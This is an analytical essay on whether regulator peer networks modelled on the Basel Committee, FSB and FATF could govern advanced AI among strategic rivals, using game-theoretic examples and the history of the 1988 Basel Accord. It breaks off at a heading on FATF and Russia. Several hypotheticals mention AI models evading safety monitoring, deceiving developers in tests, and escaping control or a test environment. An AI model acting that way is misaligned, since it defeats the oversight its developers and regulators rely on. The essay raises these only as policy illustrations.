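# Whether regulator peer networks can work among strategic rivals in AI

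## What regulator peer networks are and why they are proposed for AI

A regulator peer network is a standing group of national agencies that sets common standards and shares information across borders, with a small secretariat and no power to compel its members. The best-known examples are in finance, where central banks, bank supervisors and finance ministries have built such groups since the 1970s. Since 2023 several writers have proposed similar networks for the most capable AI systems, and some of them want both the United States and China to be members. Those two countries are strategic rivals in AI, meaning that each treats the other's gains in the technology as a threat to its own security or power. The financial networks began among the like-minded, rich market economies of the G10 and the G7 and took in other powers later.

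### How the financial networks operate

Three bodies matter most here. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum standards for the safety of banks, especially for the capital they must hold against losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches for risks to the whole financial system and coordinates the bodies that write standards for its parts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

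In her chapter on finance for Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies for AI policy, Christina Parajon Skinner traces most such bodies to a crisis or a gap in international law. The failure of the West German bank Herstatt prompted the G10 central bank governors to found the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. The G7 set up FATF in the 1980s because drug traffickers were laundering money through the world's banks, and after the crash of 2008 the G20 turned an older forum into the FSB. Skinner writes that regulators wanted these groups to stop regulatory arbitrage, in which risky business moves to the country with the laxest rules. They also hoped to spot dangers that no single supervisor could see from home, get to know their foreign counterparts before the next emergency, and have a way to shame laggards. These aims also appeal to people who worry about AI.

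Most participants in these networks are working regulators and finance officials. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. Four are American, including the Federal Reserve Board, and two are Chinese, the People's Bank of China and the National Financial Regulatory Administration. The FSB's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 70 member institutions, including finance ministries, from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies. FATF's members, which include China, are whole jurisdictions that send officials and experts. American and Chinese officials therefore already meet in all three bodies. Politics can still keep officials away from meetings. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB, has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings,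 and the Russian authorities have agreed not to attend the FSB's.

All three bodies decide by consensus, and their decisions have no legal force. The bodies rely instead on commitments from their members. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, for example, members promise to write the Committee's standards into domestic rules by an agreed date, let other members review the result, and promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests".

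Experts from the member agencies draft the Committee's standards in working groups. The Committee publishes each draft for comment, normally for 90 days, and then adopts a final version. Each member then puts that version through its own rule-making. Skinner explains that American agencies must rewrite the text to suit the American financial system, publish a proposal and take comments before the rule binds any bank. In 2024 they were still finishing Basel III, the package of bank rules that the Committee adopted in 2010.

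The home agency, the national authority responsible for the bank, then supervises it. That agency, rather than the Basel Committee, examines the bank's books, questions its managers and imposes any penalty.

Members check one another's rules and supervision. In the Basel Committee, a team from several jurisdictions compares a member's rules with the committee's standard and publishes a grade. The FSB reviews either a single country or a single theme across its membership. FATF goes furthest. Its *Mandate* (2019) requires each member jurisdiction to undergo a "mutual evaluation", which FATF then publishes. The country hands over its laws and regulations, and a visiting team asks for evidence that they work in practice. FATF puts jurisdictions with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list, and its members coordinate action to protect the financial system from them. According to Skinner,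 such bodies have no formal power to force anyone to comply.

This division of labour keeps the central staff small. The FSB ran on an average of 38 staff and 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, and the BIS gave it free office space and administrative support. Most of its staff are on secondment from member authorities, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, and the Basel secretariat works in much the same way. FATF had 71 people, including secondees, and a budget of nearly 13 million euros, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* (2023). Its secretariat is housed in the Paris headquarters of the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, but is independent of it, according to FATF's *25 years and beyond*. National agencies do and pay for the costly work of examining individual banks' books. But a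 secretariat of forty has nobody to send into a bank, so most of what it can learn about a firm is what the home agency chooses to pass on.

An inspectorate, unlike a peer network, employs its own people to check compliance on site. They do not answer to the state under inspection, and an agreement gives them rights of access. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and which can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, compared its visits to those of a lift company, since a notice saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less convincing. An inspectorate thus gives other states a second source of information, independent of the inspected state's own regulator, but it also lets outsiders see things that the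 state would rather keep to itself.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of using the financial model for AI took shape in the summer of 2023, when the model being discussed in the news was the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders had called for a similar body for AI that May.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. They named as precedents FATF, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how well states oversee their airlines. Ho and colleagues treat these bodies as differing in degree, on a scale of how intrusive monitoring is. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a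 more intrusive form, an international body checks whether each jurisdiction has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as FATF and ICAO do. In the most intrusive form, inspectors visit large data centres. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Ho and colleagues think monitoring may be needed where states have an incentive to undercut each other's commitments. Strategic rivals have that incentive, but Ho and colleagues also expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.

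*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an arrangement in the middle of that scale. Its International AI Organization would certify states rather than firms. To be certified, a state would have to license large AI models (the paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 computing operations in training), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about a thousand specialised chips. The national regulator would grant the licences and monitor the firms. The international body would judge whether the national regulator's rules met the standard and whether the regulator could enforce them.

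Enforcement would rely on a market-access penalty, which is the loss of customers, finance or listing rights abroad for non-compliance. Certified states would refuse to import any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to export chips to that state. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues would also make the import ban a condition of certification, so that states would punish others by default and would need political effort to avoid doing so, since refusing would put their own certificates at risk.

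Trager and colleagues would leave oversight of firms to their domestic regulators to protect the firms' secrets. A serious safety evaluation may require access to a model's internals and training methods, and an international official who saw these might pass them to a competitor. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers broadly agree on the purposes of nuclear safeguards and air safety but have diverging interests on AI, and that some governments might use the monitoring body to look inside a rival's best firms. The scheme also excludes military AI and assumes that the leading states will have built competent regulators of their own.

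A third proposal came from Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Their Geotechnology Stability Board follows the FSB in name and design. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes it as a technocratic body backed by national regulators. The board would look for weak points, coordinate the response to AI-driven disruptions, and work with large technology companies, because they matter to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks matter to finance. Bremmer and Suleyman gave the job of restraining the race between the United States and China to a separate regime, modelled on Cold War arms control, with monitoring and verification of advanced chips and data centres, which suggests they did not think the FSB's design would be enough between rivals.

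Governments have since formed looser groupings, including a network of national AI safety institutes. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend having many overlapping groups instead of a central authority. They argue that such groups adapt faster than a single organisation, and that if one stalls, the others can continue. Their "network of networks" extends well beyond regulators to include companies, standards bodies and civil society. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, and describe cooperation between the United States and China on AI up to then as tentative and narrow.

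### Wagman's case for finance over arms control

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who has chaired both Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and FATF's risk group, makes the boldest claim for the financial model. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) starts from a collective action problem. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not, and no government can credibly restrain its own companies until China and every other major AI power make a comparable commitment. Wagman thinks nuclear arms control, the model most people turn to for this problem, is the wrong one.

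Part of her argument is that private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world, whereas governments built nuclear weapons in facilities that outsiders could identify and with tests that they could verify. In this respect AI resembles banking, where firms compete hard across borders, their systems connect in real time, and no single institution can contain the danger from terrorist financing or financial crime. Rules for such a sector have to place duties on companies as well as governments, as FATF's standards do.

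FATF's members agreed on standards and put them into effect at home without waiting decades for parliaments to ratify a treaty. In Wagman's account, they also spread responsibility over a coalition so wide that countries had much to lose by evading the standards, and those that fell short faced consequences. She would build the AI version in the same order, beginning with shared commitments on the risks that everyone already accepts. These would lead to criteria based on real-world outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Independent panels, with experts from government and industry, would then assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain trust, cooperation and access to markets, while the others would face escalating consequences. Wagman considers an understanding between Washington and Beijing essential but insufficient, and looks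 to a broader coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure.

Wagman's points about private developers and treaties are strong. Her evidence that the financial system "did change behaviour at scale" is thinner. It rests mainly on her own experience and on the adoption of FATF's framework for crypto-assets by more than 120 countries, which doesn't show that those countries catch criminals with it. The nuclear comparison also works against her argument. If AI really has no identifiable facilities and no verifiable tests, outsiders have fewer ways to catch a false report, so a system that relies on reports needs more honesty from its members than arms control did. Ho and colleagues are less pessimistic here, because advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing hardware that others may be able to track. Wagman's panels would also go beyond FATF's evaluations by judging individual companies.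 She does not explain how the panels would get access to a company, or whether they would have to rely on what its home agency told them.

### The objection from rivalry

A network learns about a firm mainly from the firm's home agency, which may not want to share what it knows when countries are racing to lead in AI. Suppose a leading American or Chinese developer discovers that its newest model can evade the company's safety monitoring. The home agency hears of it first, and perhaps no other government does. Telling its peers might lead to import bans on the company, give a rival a hint of what the model can do, and embarrass a firm that the government counts as a national asset. So the agency may shield the company. Shielding seldom requires an outright lie, because the agency can withhold the news, soften it, or delay it until the company has a fix.

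The agency also has reasons to be candid. A dangerous fault may hurt its own public first, and the agency may want a warning in return when the rival's model goes wrong. Whether it is candid probably depends on what the network asks it to report.

Market-access penalties, which Trager and colleagues and Wagman both rely on, do not remove the difficulty. Importing states can punish only the failures they know about, and heavier penalties give a home agency more reason to conceal them.

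## Sorting tasks by whether rivals gain from honesty

A home agency may be candid about some matters and not others, so anyone judging a proposal for an AI network has to take its tasks one at a time and ask what a government would gain from honesty if its rival might be lying. Scholars of international law have debated a version of this question since the early 2000s, mostly with financial regulators in mind, using simple models from game theory. Applied to AI, these models help separate the tasks a network could manage by itself from those that also need independent detection, meaning a way for other countries to learn of a concealed problem without the home agency's help.

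### Slaughter's case and Verdier's answer

The best-known case for government networks is Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004). Slaughter, an American international lawyer, starts from the fact that many global problems have domestic causes, so domestic officials have to fix them. Diplomats who negotiate a treaty leave other people to carry it out, whereas officials in a network carry out the solutions they agree on themselves. They cannot give each other orders, so they rely on persuasion, expertise and example. But once foreign colleagues have convinced a regulator, that regulator can use legal powers at home to act.

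Much of Slaughter's evidence comes from American agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American stock markets, signed memoranda of understanding with foreign regulators and ran training institutes for hundreds of their staff. If a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to cooperate, the SEC generally asked it to seek them from its legislature. Slaughter also hoped that networks would in time discipline themselves. Norms of integrity and competence might take hold if officials cared about their reputation among colleagues and the network set clear criteria for joining and staying.

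That hope matters for AI because reputation is almost the only thing in a bare network that discourages shielding. Slaughter presented the hope as a vision of what networks could become, and acknowledged that she could only generalise from clusters of examples. Many of those examples involve regulators who wanted to learn from a more experienced agency and had little reason to deceive it. Two powers competing for the lead in the same technology have more reason to deceive each other.

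Pierre-Hugues Verdier, then a law professor at Boston University, answered Slaughter in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argued that domestic law and politics tie regulators to their own country's interests, so they cannot simply pursue the best global policy. When countries want different standards, their regulators bargain as diplomats would, but with less to offer. A government can give way on farm tariffs to win on patents, while a bank supervisor has only bank rules to trade. Networks therefore tend to settle such disputes by weakening the standard or adopting whatever the most powerful members want. Afterwards, domestic firms press their own regulator for lenient treatment, and the network can neither monitor nor punish a regulator that gives in. Verdier expected such standards to break down over time, and cited the Basel Accord on bank capital as an example.

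Verdier found successes where countries wanted the same thing. Securities regulators in the developed markets worked together against fraud, and antitrust authorities reduced delays in their reviews of international mergers. Offshore financial centres were harder to bring in because many attract business with laxer and less transparent rules, so powerful countries resorted to coercion through bodies such as the OECD and FATF. Verdier (2013) also noted that progress varied greatly by subject, with detailed rules on bank capital long in place but negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

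### Three games

Three games underlie Verdier's argument, and they differ in what each side gains by defecting. In the tables, country A chooses a row and country B a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs, probabilities and costs in the worked examples are illustrative.

Suppose that two agencies need a common form for describing AI incidents, and that either of two forms will do. This is pure coordination.

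| | B uses form X | B uses form Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses form X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses form Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matched cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would want to change its choice alone. Once the agencies have settled on a form, neither gains by dropping it or lying about which one it uses. Each only needs to find out what the other will do, and a phone call or a working group is enough for that.

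Now suppose that each country has developed its own test for dangerous capabilities and wants the other to adopt it. This is still a coordination game, but the countries disagree about whose test to use.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Each country prefers its own standard, but would rather adopt the rival's (a payoff of 2) than have no common standard (a payoff of 0). Both may hold out for a long time and bluff about how stubborn they are. If they agree, the agreement sustains itself, because a country that went back to its own standard would be worse off.

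The prisoner's dilemma lacks this safeguard. Suppose that both countries have promised to report any model that passes an agreed limit.

| | B reports honestly | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A conceals** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B reports honestly, A gets 5 by concealing and 3 by reporting honestly. If B conceals, A gets 1 by concealing and nothing by reporting honestly. A does better by concealing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore conceal and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had reported honestly. Getting to know each other better does not help, because both sides already understand the situation. To get both to report honestly, something has to reduce the payoff from concealing.

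Verdier expects networks to do well at pure coordination and to struggle with the other two games. His critics mostly dispute the middle case, in which countries want to agree but prefer different terms.

### How much conflict a network can stand

David Zaring, a legal scholar who had written about financial networks since the 1990s, defended them in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, on the law blog Opinio Juris. He asked whether networks fail more often than the alternatives. States break treaties too, and nearly universal membership has often left organisations such as the United Nations inactive. He also questioned why coordination should count as a minor achievement, since most contracts are also deals from which both sides expect to benefit. He thought specialists may spot chances to coordinate that diplomats would miss. But he conceded that the Basel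 Committee and its sister bodies had made almost no response to the financial crisis then under way, and he gave networks only qualified support.

Comparing networks with the alternatives is sensible, especially for AI, where a treaty between the United States and China may be out of reach. But the comparison can miss the risk of false reassurance. If a network wrongly reports that all is well, governments may stop checking for themselves, which could leave them worse off than having no network.

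*What Makes Networks Effective*, a draft paper by Zaring from the same year, looked at several networks that the SEC belonged to or dealt with. Some rely on familiarity and goodwill, and members can leave them easily. With others, a country that leaves or ignores the rules faces real disadvantages, much as a person who gives up the telephone loses touch with everyone who has one. Zaring thought the second kind was the most likely to succeed. He placed the international organisation of securities regulators in the first kind, and it had not produced standards as widely followed as Basel's. In his view, the private board that writes international accounting standards had done better because its standards had become hard for a country to do without.

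Security officials have more experience with rivals than securities regulators do. In *Varieties of Cooperation*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) asked when governments prefer networks to treaty organisations for security cooperation. She found that networks appeal mainly because they are flexible, leaving governments free to change course and get round constraints at home and abroad. They suit states that hesitate to sign a treaty because they want to protect their sovereignty or because the future is too uncertain, and both reasons apply to AI. Treaty organisations, by contrast, are meant to make promises between states more credible.

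Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's cases include the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal effort to stop illicit shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction, and the treaty-based Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Kahler's summary of the findings in *Networked Politics*, governments choose networks above all when a club of like-minded states wants a flexible way to pursue aims they already share. Flexibility is less useful when a state needs others to believe its commitments. Together, Zaring's and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's conclusions present a problem for anyone designing an AI network, because rivals will most readily join a network that they can easily leave or ignore, but such a network will constrain them least.

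One of Verdier's worries, that regulators have too little to trade, may be easier to address. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal, 2021) describes a growing pattern in which heads of government meet informally to settle political aims, and specialist agencies then work out the details directly with one another. Unlike regulators, leaders can offer a concession on chips or tariffs in return for one on AI safety. That helps rivals strike a bargain, but it does not help them check whether the other side is keeping to it.

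The most thorough defence of networks under conflict is Robert Ahdieh's *Coordination and Conflict* (2015). Ahdieh, another legal scholar, thinks the critics confuse conflict with a temptation to cheat. Two countries can want very different things and still each prefer an agreement to none. When such countries fail to agree, it is because they have misjudged each other's intentions, and a network can correct that.

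Ahdieh takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies keep a limited war limited. A retreating army and its pursuers may both expect the fighting to stop at a river because the river stands out. Schelling called such a place a focal point. Regulators also look for a focal point when they choose between standards. In a network, they can see which standard the other members are moving towards and judge who is really prepared to hold out. A government may also find it easier to give way to an international committee than to a rival. Ahdieh extends the argument to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Their interests conflict sharply, but each would rather swerve than crash.

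One of Ahdieh's examples is accounting, where the SEC resisted the international standards for years but gradually became more receptive as their dominance became clearer. American companies kept their own rules, so the success was partial, but it supports his claim that countries with opposed preferences can move closer without anyone forcing them. Ahdieh is persuasive about disputes over standards but has less to offer on the prisoner's dilemma, and he concedes that networks may often lack the capacity to enforce. He and Verdier differ mainly over how many regulatory problems are prisoner's dilemmas.

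### Why a short race needs better detection

Networks bring the same agencies together year after year, and Ahdieh notes that repetition is the classic remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. How well this works depends on how likely cheating is to be detected and how much the countries value future cooperation.

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above in every round. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability q, and cooperation then ends for good. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if governments are impatient or the race may end before the next round.

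Cheating once brings a gain of 2 now, because the payoff is 5 instead of 3. If the other side catches the cheat, the payoff in every later round drops from 3 to 1, a loss of 2 each time. One unit in every later round is worth

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

today. The expected loss from cheating is therefore q × 2d/(1 − d), and honesty holds if this is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

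The 2s cancel because the gain from cheating happens to equal the loss per round after discovery. If the gain were twice as large, the required q would double.

With d = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so honesty holds if each side can catch one cheat in four. With d = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so each side has to catch two in three. If governments are perfectly patient and d reflects only the chance of another round, the race lasts five rounds on average when d = 0.8 and two and a half when d = 0.6. Below d = 0.5, the threshold is above 1, so even certain detection would not be enough.

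Slow detection similarly weakens deterrence. If d is again 0.6 and the other side always discovers cheating but takes two rounds to do so, a country that cheats once gets 5, then 3, and then 1 in every later round. That is worth 7.7 today, compared with 7.5 for honesty, so the country cheats even though it knows it will be caught. With d = 0.8, the same delay would still comfortably deter it.

Bank supervisors can expect to deal with each other for decades, but many people in AI expect the decisive part of the race to last only a few years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how time affects an agreed pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frontier. The follower would need 12 months to catch up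 at the start of the pause, but less than six two years later. The other country would therefore have less time to respond and need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

Those dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they should not guide a negotiator. The direction of the result is more robust and matches the simple calculation above. Gan also finds that deterrence is harder between closely matched countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

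Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two competing companies and think it might also apply to the United States and China. If a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A network could shorten this delay by collecting information about internal models from home agencies, but the agencies would have to be honest about what their governments most want to hide.

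### The home agency's decision

The repeated game treats each country as a single player. In practice, officials at the home agency decide whether to report a particular problem, and their concerns are narrower than the future of the AI race.

Let B be the agency's gain from warning others, which includes the help that it gets in containing the problem and the warnings that it can expect in return. Let C be the cost of disclosure, such as embarrassment or clues for a rival. Let S be the loss if others expose the concealment, and q the probability that they do. Reporting is worth B − C to the agency. Concealment costs it qS on average, so the agency reports if B − C is greater than −qS, or

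B + qS > C.

With B = 3, S = 20 and C = 10, the agency reports if 3 + 20q is greater than 10, which means q must be above 0.35. Below that it keeps quiet, even though exposure would hurt it twice as much as disclosure.

If B is larger than C, the agency reports even when nobody could find out that it had stayed silent. Slaughter's networks were mostly in this situation, and a network can make it more common by making warnings more useful and disclosure less painful. Between rivals, however, B may be small or even negative, since a warning that saves the other side from a disaster also helps a competitor.

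Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for detection. If the chance of exposure were 0.05, S would have to exceed 140 for the agency to report, and few governments could credibly threaten each other with a loss fourteen times the harm from disclosure.

The threshold also depends on whether importing states punish the fault or its concealment. Suppose they add a market-access penalty of 10 for the fault itself, however it comes to light. Both C and S rise by 10, and the threshold goes up from 0.35 to 17/30, or about 0.57. If they apply the penalty only to concealment, C stays at 10, S rises to 30, and the threshold falls to about 0.23. The import bans that Trager and colleagues and Wagman have in mind could therefore make home agencies more or less honest, depending on whether a country that owns up is treated better than one that others catch.

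### Where the AI tasks fall

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, similarly treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination game, sometimes with a dispute over whose standard wins. The four tasks that come up most often for a regulator peer network sort roughly as follows.

| Task | Likely game | Does honesty pay without detection? |
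|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Coordination, often with a dispute over whose method wins | Usually |
| Incident alerts | Varies with the incident | Yes, if a warning brings prompt help |
| Disclosure of capabilities | Often a prisoner's dilemma | Seldom, for the most advanced models |
| Limits on training | Prisoner's dilemma with a large prize for cheating | No, unless both sides fear an accident enough |

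Sharing test methods is the most promising task. A country that receives a method for checking whether a model deceives its users can try it on its own models, so it needs to take very little on trust. Rivals are likely to quarrel over whose method becomes the standard, since developers that have built their products around one set of tests would find it expensive to switch. In antitrust, Slaughter reports, the United States preferred a network to a treaty because it disagreed with its main trading partners and had much to lose in formal negotiations. Some countries then converged on the American model and others on the European one. An AI network might likewise end up with an American and a Chinese family of tests, but it could still be useful for translating results between them.

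Some tests do not belong in this class. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that evaluating whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side. Agreeing on how to test is also much easier than sharing the scores, so members of a network can harmonise their tests without learning how any particular model performs on them.

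Under the reporting condition, an agency will report some incidents but not others. If an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is spreading through computers in several countries, the home agency badly wants help, so B might be 8. Other governments will probably trace the agent anyway, so q might be 0.6. With S and C still at 20 and 10, B + qS is 8 + 12 = 20, twice C, and the agency reports. Suppose instead that a model deceived its developer during an internal test. Nobody outside was affected and few people know, so B might be 1 and q 0.1. The sum is then 3, well below C, and the agency stays silent. The internal failure may be the more valuable warning, because it comes before any harm.

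Sharing alerts also creates a small prisoner's dilemma. Ahdieh mentions the risk that a securities regulator might promise to exchange evidence, then renege once it has its partner's data. An AI agency could likewise collect other countries' warnings and withhold its own. Frequent exchange of minor alerts reduces the temptation, since neither side risks much and each can stop as soon as the other does. But an agency could keep sending trivial alerts and still suppress an important one.

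Disclosing capabilities is harder because each side's security depends on its position relative to the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If a country shares what a new model can do, and how, and this raises both countries' capability by x, its own security changes by (1 − ψ)x. When rivalry is weak, such as ψ = 0.2, the country keeps most of the benefit. At ψ = 1 it gains nothing, and above that it becomes less secure, even though both countries have become more capable.

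Governments sometimes want to show their strength, to deter an enemy or impress customers. Regulators in a network might therefore hear a lot about flattering capabilities and little about secret or embarrassing ones. Independent checks could correct this bias, but they face the transparency-security trade-off, in which enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit.

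Limits on training combine all the conditions that make honesty difficult. Secretly breaking a limit could bring a decisive lead, worth far more than the gain of 2 in the worked example, so the required probability of detection is higher. Rivals may have little time to respond. An agency would also have to report a breach that its own government had approved, or perhaps ordered. Candour among regulators can't solve these problems, so a proposal that relies on a peer network to uphold such limits needs a separate source of information about who is training what.

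### When an accident threatens both sides

This classification assumes that a country that secretly races ahead keeps the benefits for itself, but a serious accident might hurt everyone. Suppose that whenever at least one country breaks the training limit, both suffer an expected loss of 3 from the added risk of disaster. We get a new game by subtracting 3 from each country's payoff in every cell of the prisoner's dilemma except the one in which both keep the limit.

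| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps the limit, A now gets 3 by keeping it and only 2 by breaking it. If B breaks the limit, A still does better to break it too, getting −2 instead of −3. Concealment is therefore no longer always the best choice, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The game takes this form once the shared loss exceeds 2, the original gain from cheating.

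*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has this structure. On that view, the danger is so great that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis had already, in 1978, treated arms build-ups as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

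Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies shows the shift in more detail. The companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If they get ahead of it, they risk a disaster that ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which the companies respond to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, as in the stag hunt. When the risk is high enough, only restraint is an equilibrium. The table can also reproduce this last result if two countries racing at once raises the expected loss to 5. Each would then get −4 by joining the other in the race and −3 by staying out, so holding back would be better whatever the other did.

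A network is much better suited to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the countries in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance, and they may not need much. With a shared loss of 3, A should keep the limit if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will. With a loss of 5 in every cell where anyone races, a one-in-four chance is enough. But A still needs some grounds for its estimate, and a statement from B's own agency is weak evidence if B might be racing.

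Governments may not believe in the shared loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that strategic defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, whereas the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. Governments may also disagree about how large the loss would be. If country A puts the expected loss at 1 while B puts it at 3, A still gains by breaking the limit. B expects this and breaks it too, although it would have preferred a pact. The more modest tasks may therefore matter beyond their immediate use. Common tests and a record of real incidents would give both governments the same evidence about how dangerous the technology is. If that evidence were alarming enough, it could turn a dispute over training limits from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

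Tasks can also move the other way. Suppose that a model escapes from its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. An alert explaining what happened would warn other countries, but it would also reveal to a rival that the model is capable of finding such flaws, and perhaps where this one is. The home agency would have a legitimate reason to remove the details, but its peers would struggle to tell whether it was protecting a secret or shielding the company.

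## How candid financial supervisors have been about their own firms

For half a century, financial supervisors have had to choose between warning foreign colleagues and protecting a domestic firm. Their record is an easy test of whether an AI network could work, because most of them worked for friendly governments and their secrets seldom had military value. Advocates of the financial model tend to credit its success to shared interests, since no country wants a banking panic or terrorists using its banks. If shared interests fully explained this success, the networks' main agreements would have needed little pressure and supervisors would have had little to hide from one another.

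### The Basel Accord and access to New York and London

The Basel Accord of 1988 was the first international standard for bank capital, which comes from shareholders and certain other sources. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so it needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages of the same value counted at half and needed $4 million, while a loan to a rich country's government needed none.

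In the familiar account, the Accord grew out of a common fear that one big bank failure could spread, because banks lend to one another across borders. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. But a regulator that raised capital requirements alone would have pushed business towards less cautious banks abroad, so every country stood to gain if all of them raised their standards together.

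In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) attribute the Accord to domestic politics instead. They argue that politicians sometimes propose international institutions to escape a dilemma at home, and that some of these institutions are meant to shift wealth from one country to another.

Congress faced such a dilemma in 1983. The government wanted more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries, and many voters saw this as a bailout of reckless banks. Congress wanted stricter capital rules in return. The banks objected that such rules would hand business to Japanese competitors, which operated with less capital and won more than a third of international lending during the 1980s. An international standard would address this objection by imposing costs on the Japanese banks too. That year Congress passed a law directing American regulators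 to press other countries for stronger bank capital.

The Basel Committee then discussed the subject for several years without settling what should count as capital. In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England broke the deadlock by announcing a joint standard. They supervised the world's two most important banking centres, so a foreign bank that hoped to expand in New York or London could expect to face the same test, although they did not openly threaten anyone. Japan agreed within the year, after winning the right for its banks to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final Accord in July 1988.

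Suppose, for illustration, that Japan gets 5 from keeping its low requirements and 3 from joining a common standard. It will refuse to join, however often its officials meet their American colleagues. But if the threat means that its banks would lose access to New York and London, which is worth 4, refusing yields only 1, and Japan signs. A network can help its members find an agreement that they all prefer to the status quo, but Japan preferred the status quo until two other members threatened its banks' access to their markets.

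The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's conclusion that the countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power in this way. Fear of bank failure still mattered, since the debt crisis had brought Congress to the subject. The Accord itself gave both motives. Its two aims, quoted in a critical paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, were a sounder banking system and "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". It is less clear that the Accord took anything from Japan, since the economist John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks had gained as it took shape.

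The Basel Accord therefore gives reason to hope that commercial rivals can agree on rules, but less reason to hope that they will do so out of common concern. Japan also relied on the United States for its defence, which China does not. And the pressure only had to produce a ratio that banks would publish, which is easier than getting officials to be open about a particular bank in trouble.

### FATF's lists and the case of Russia

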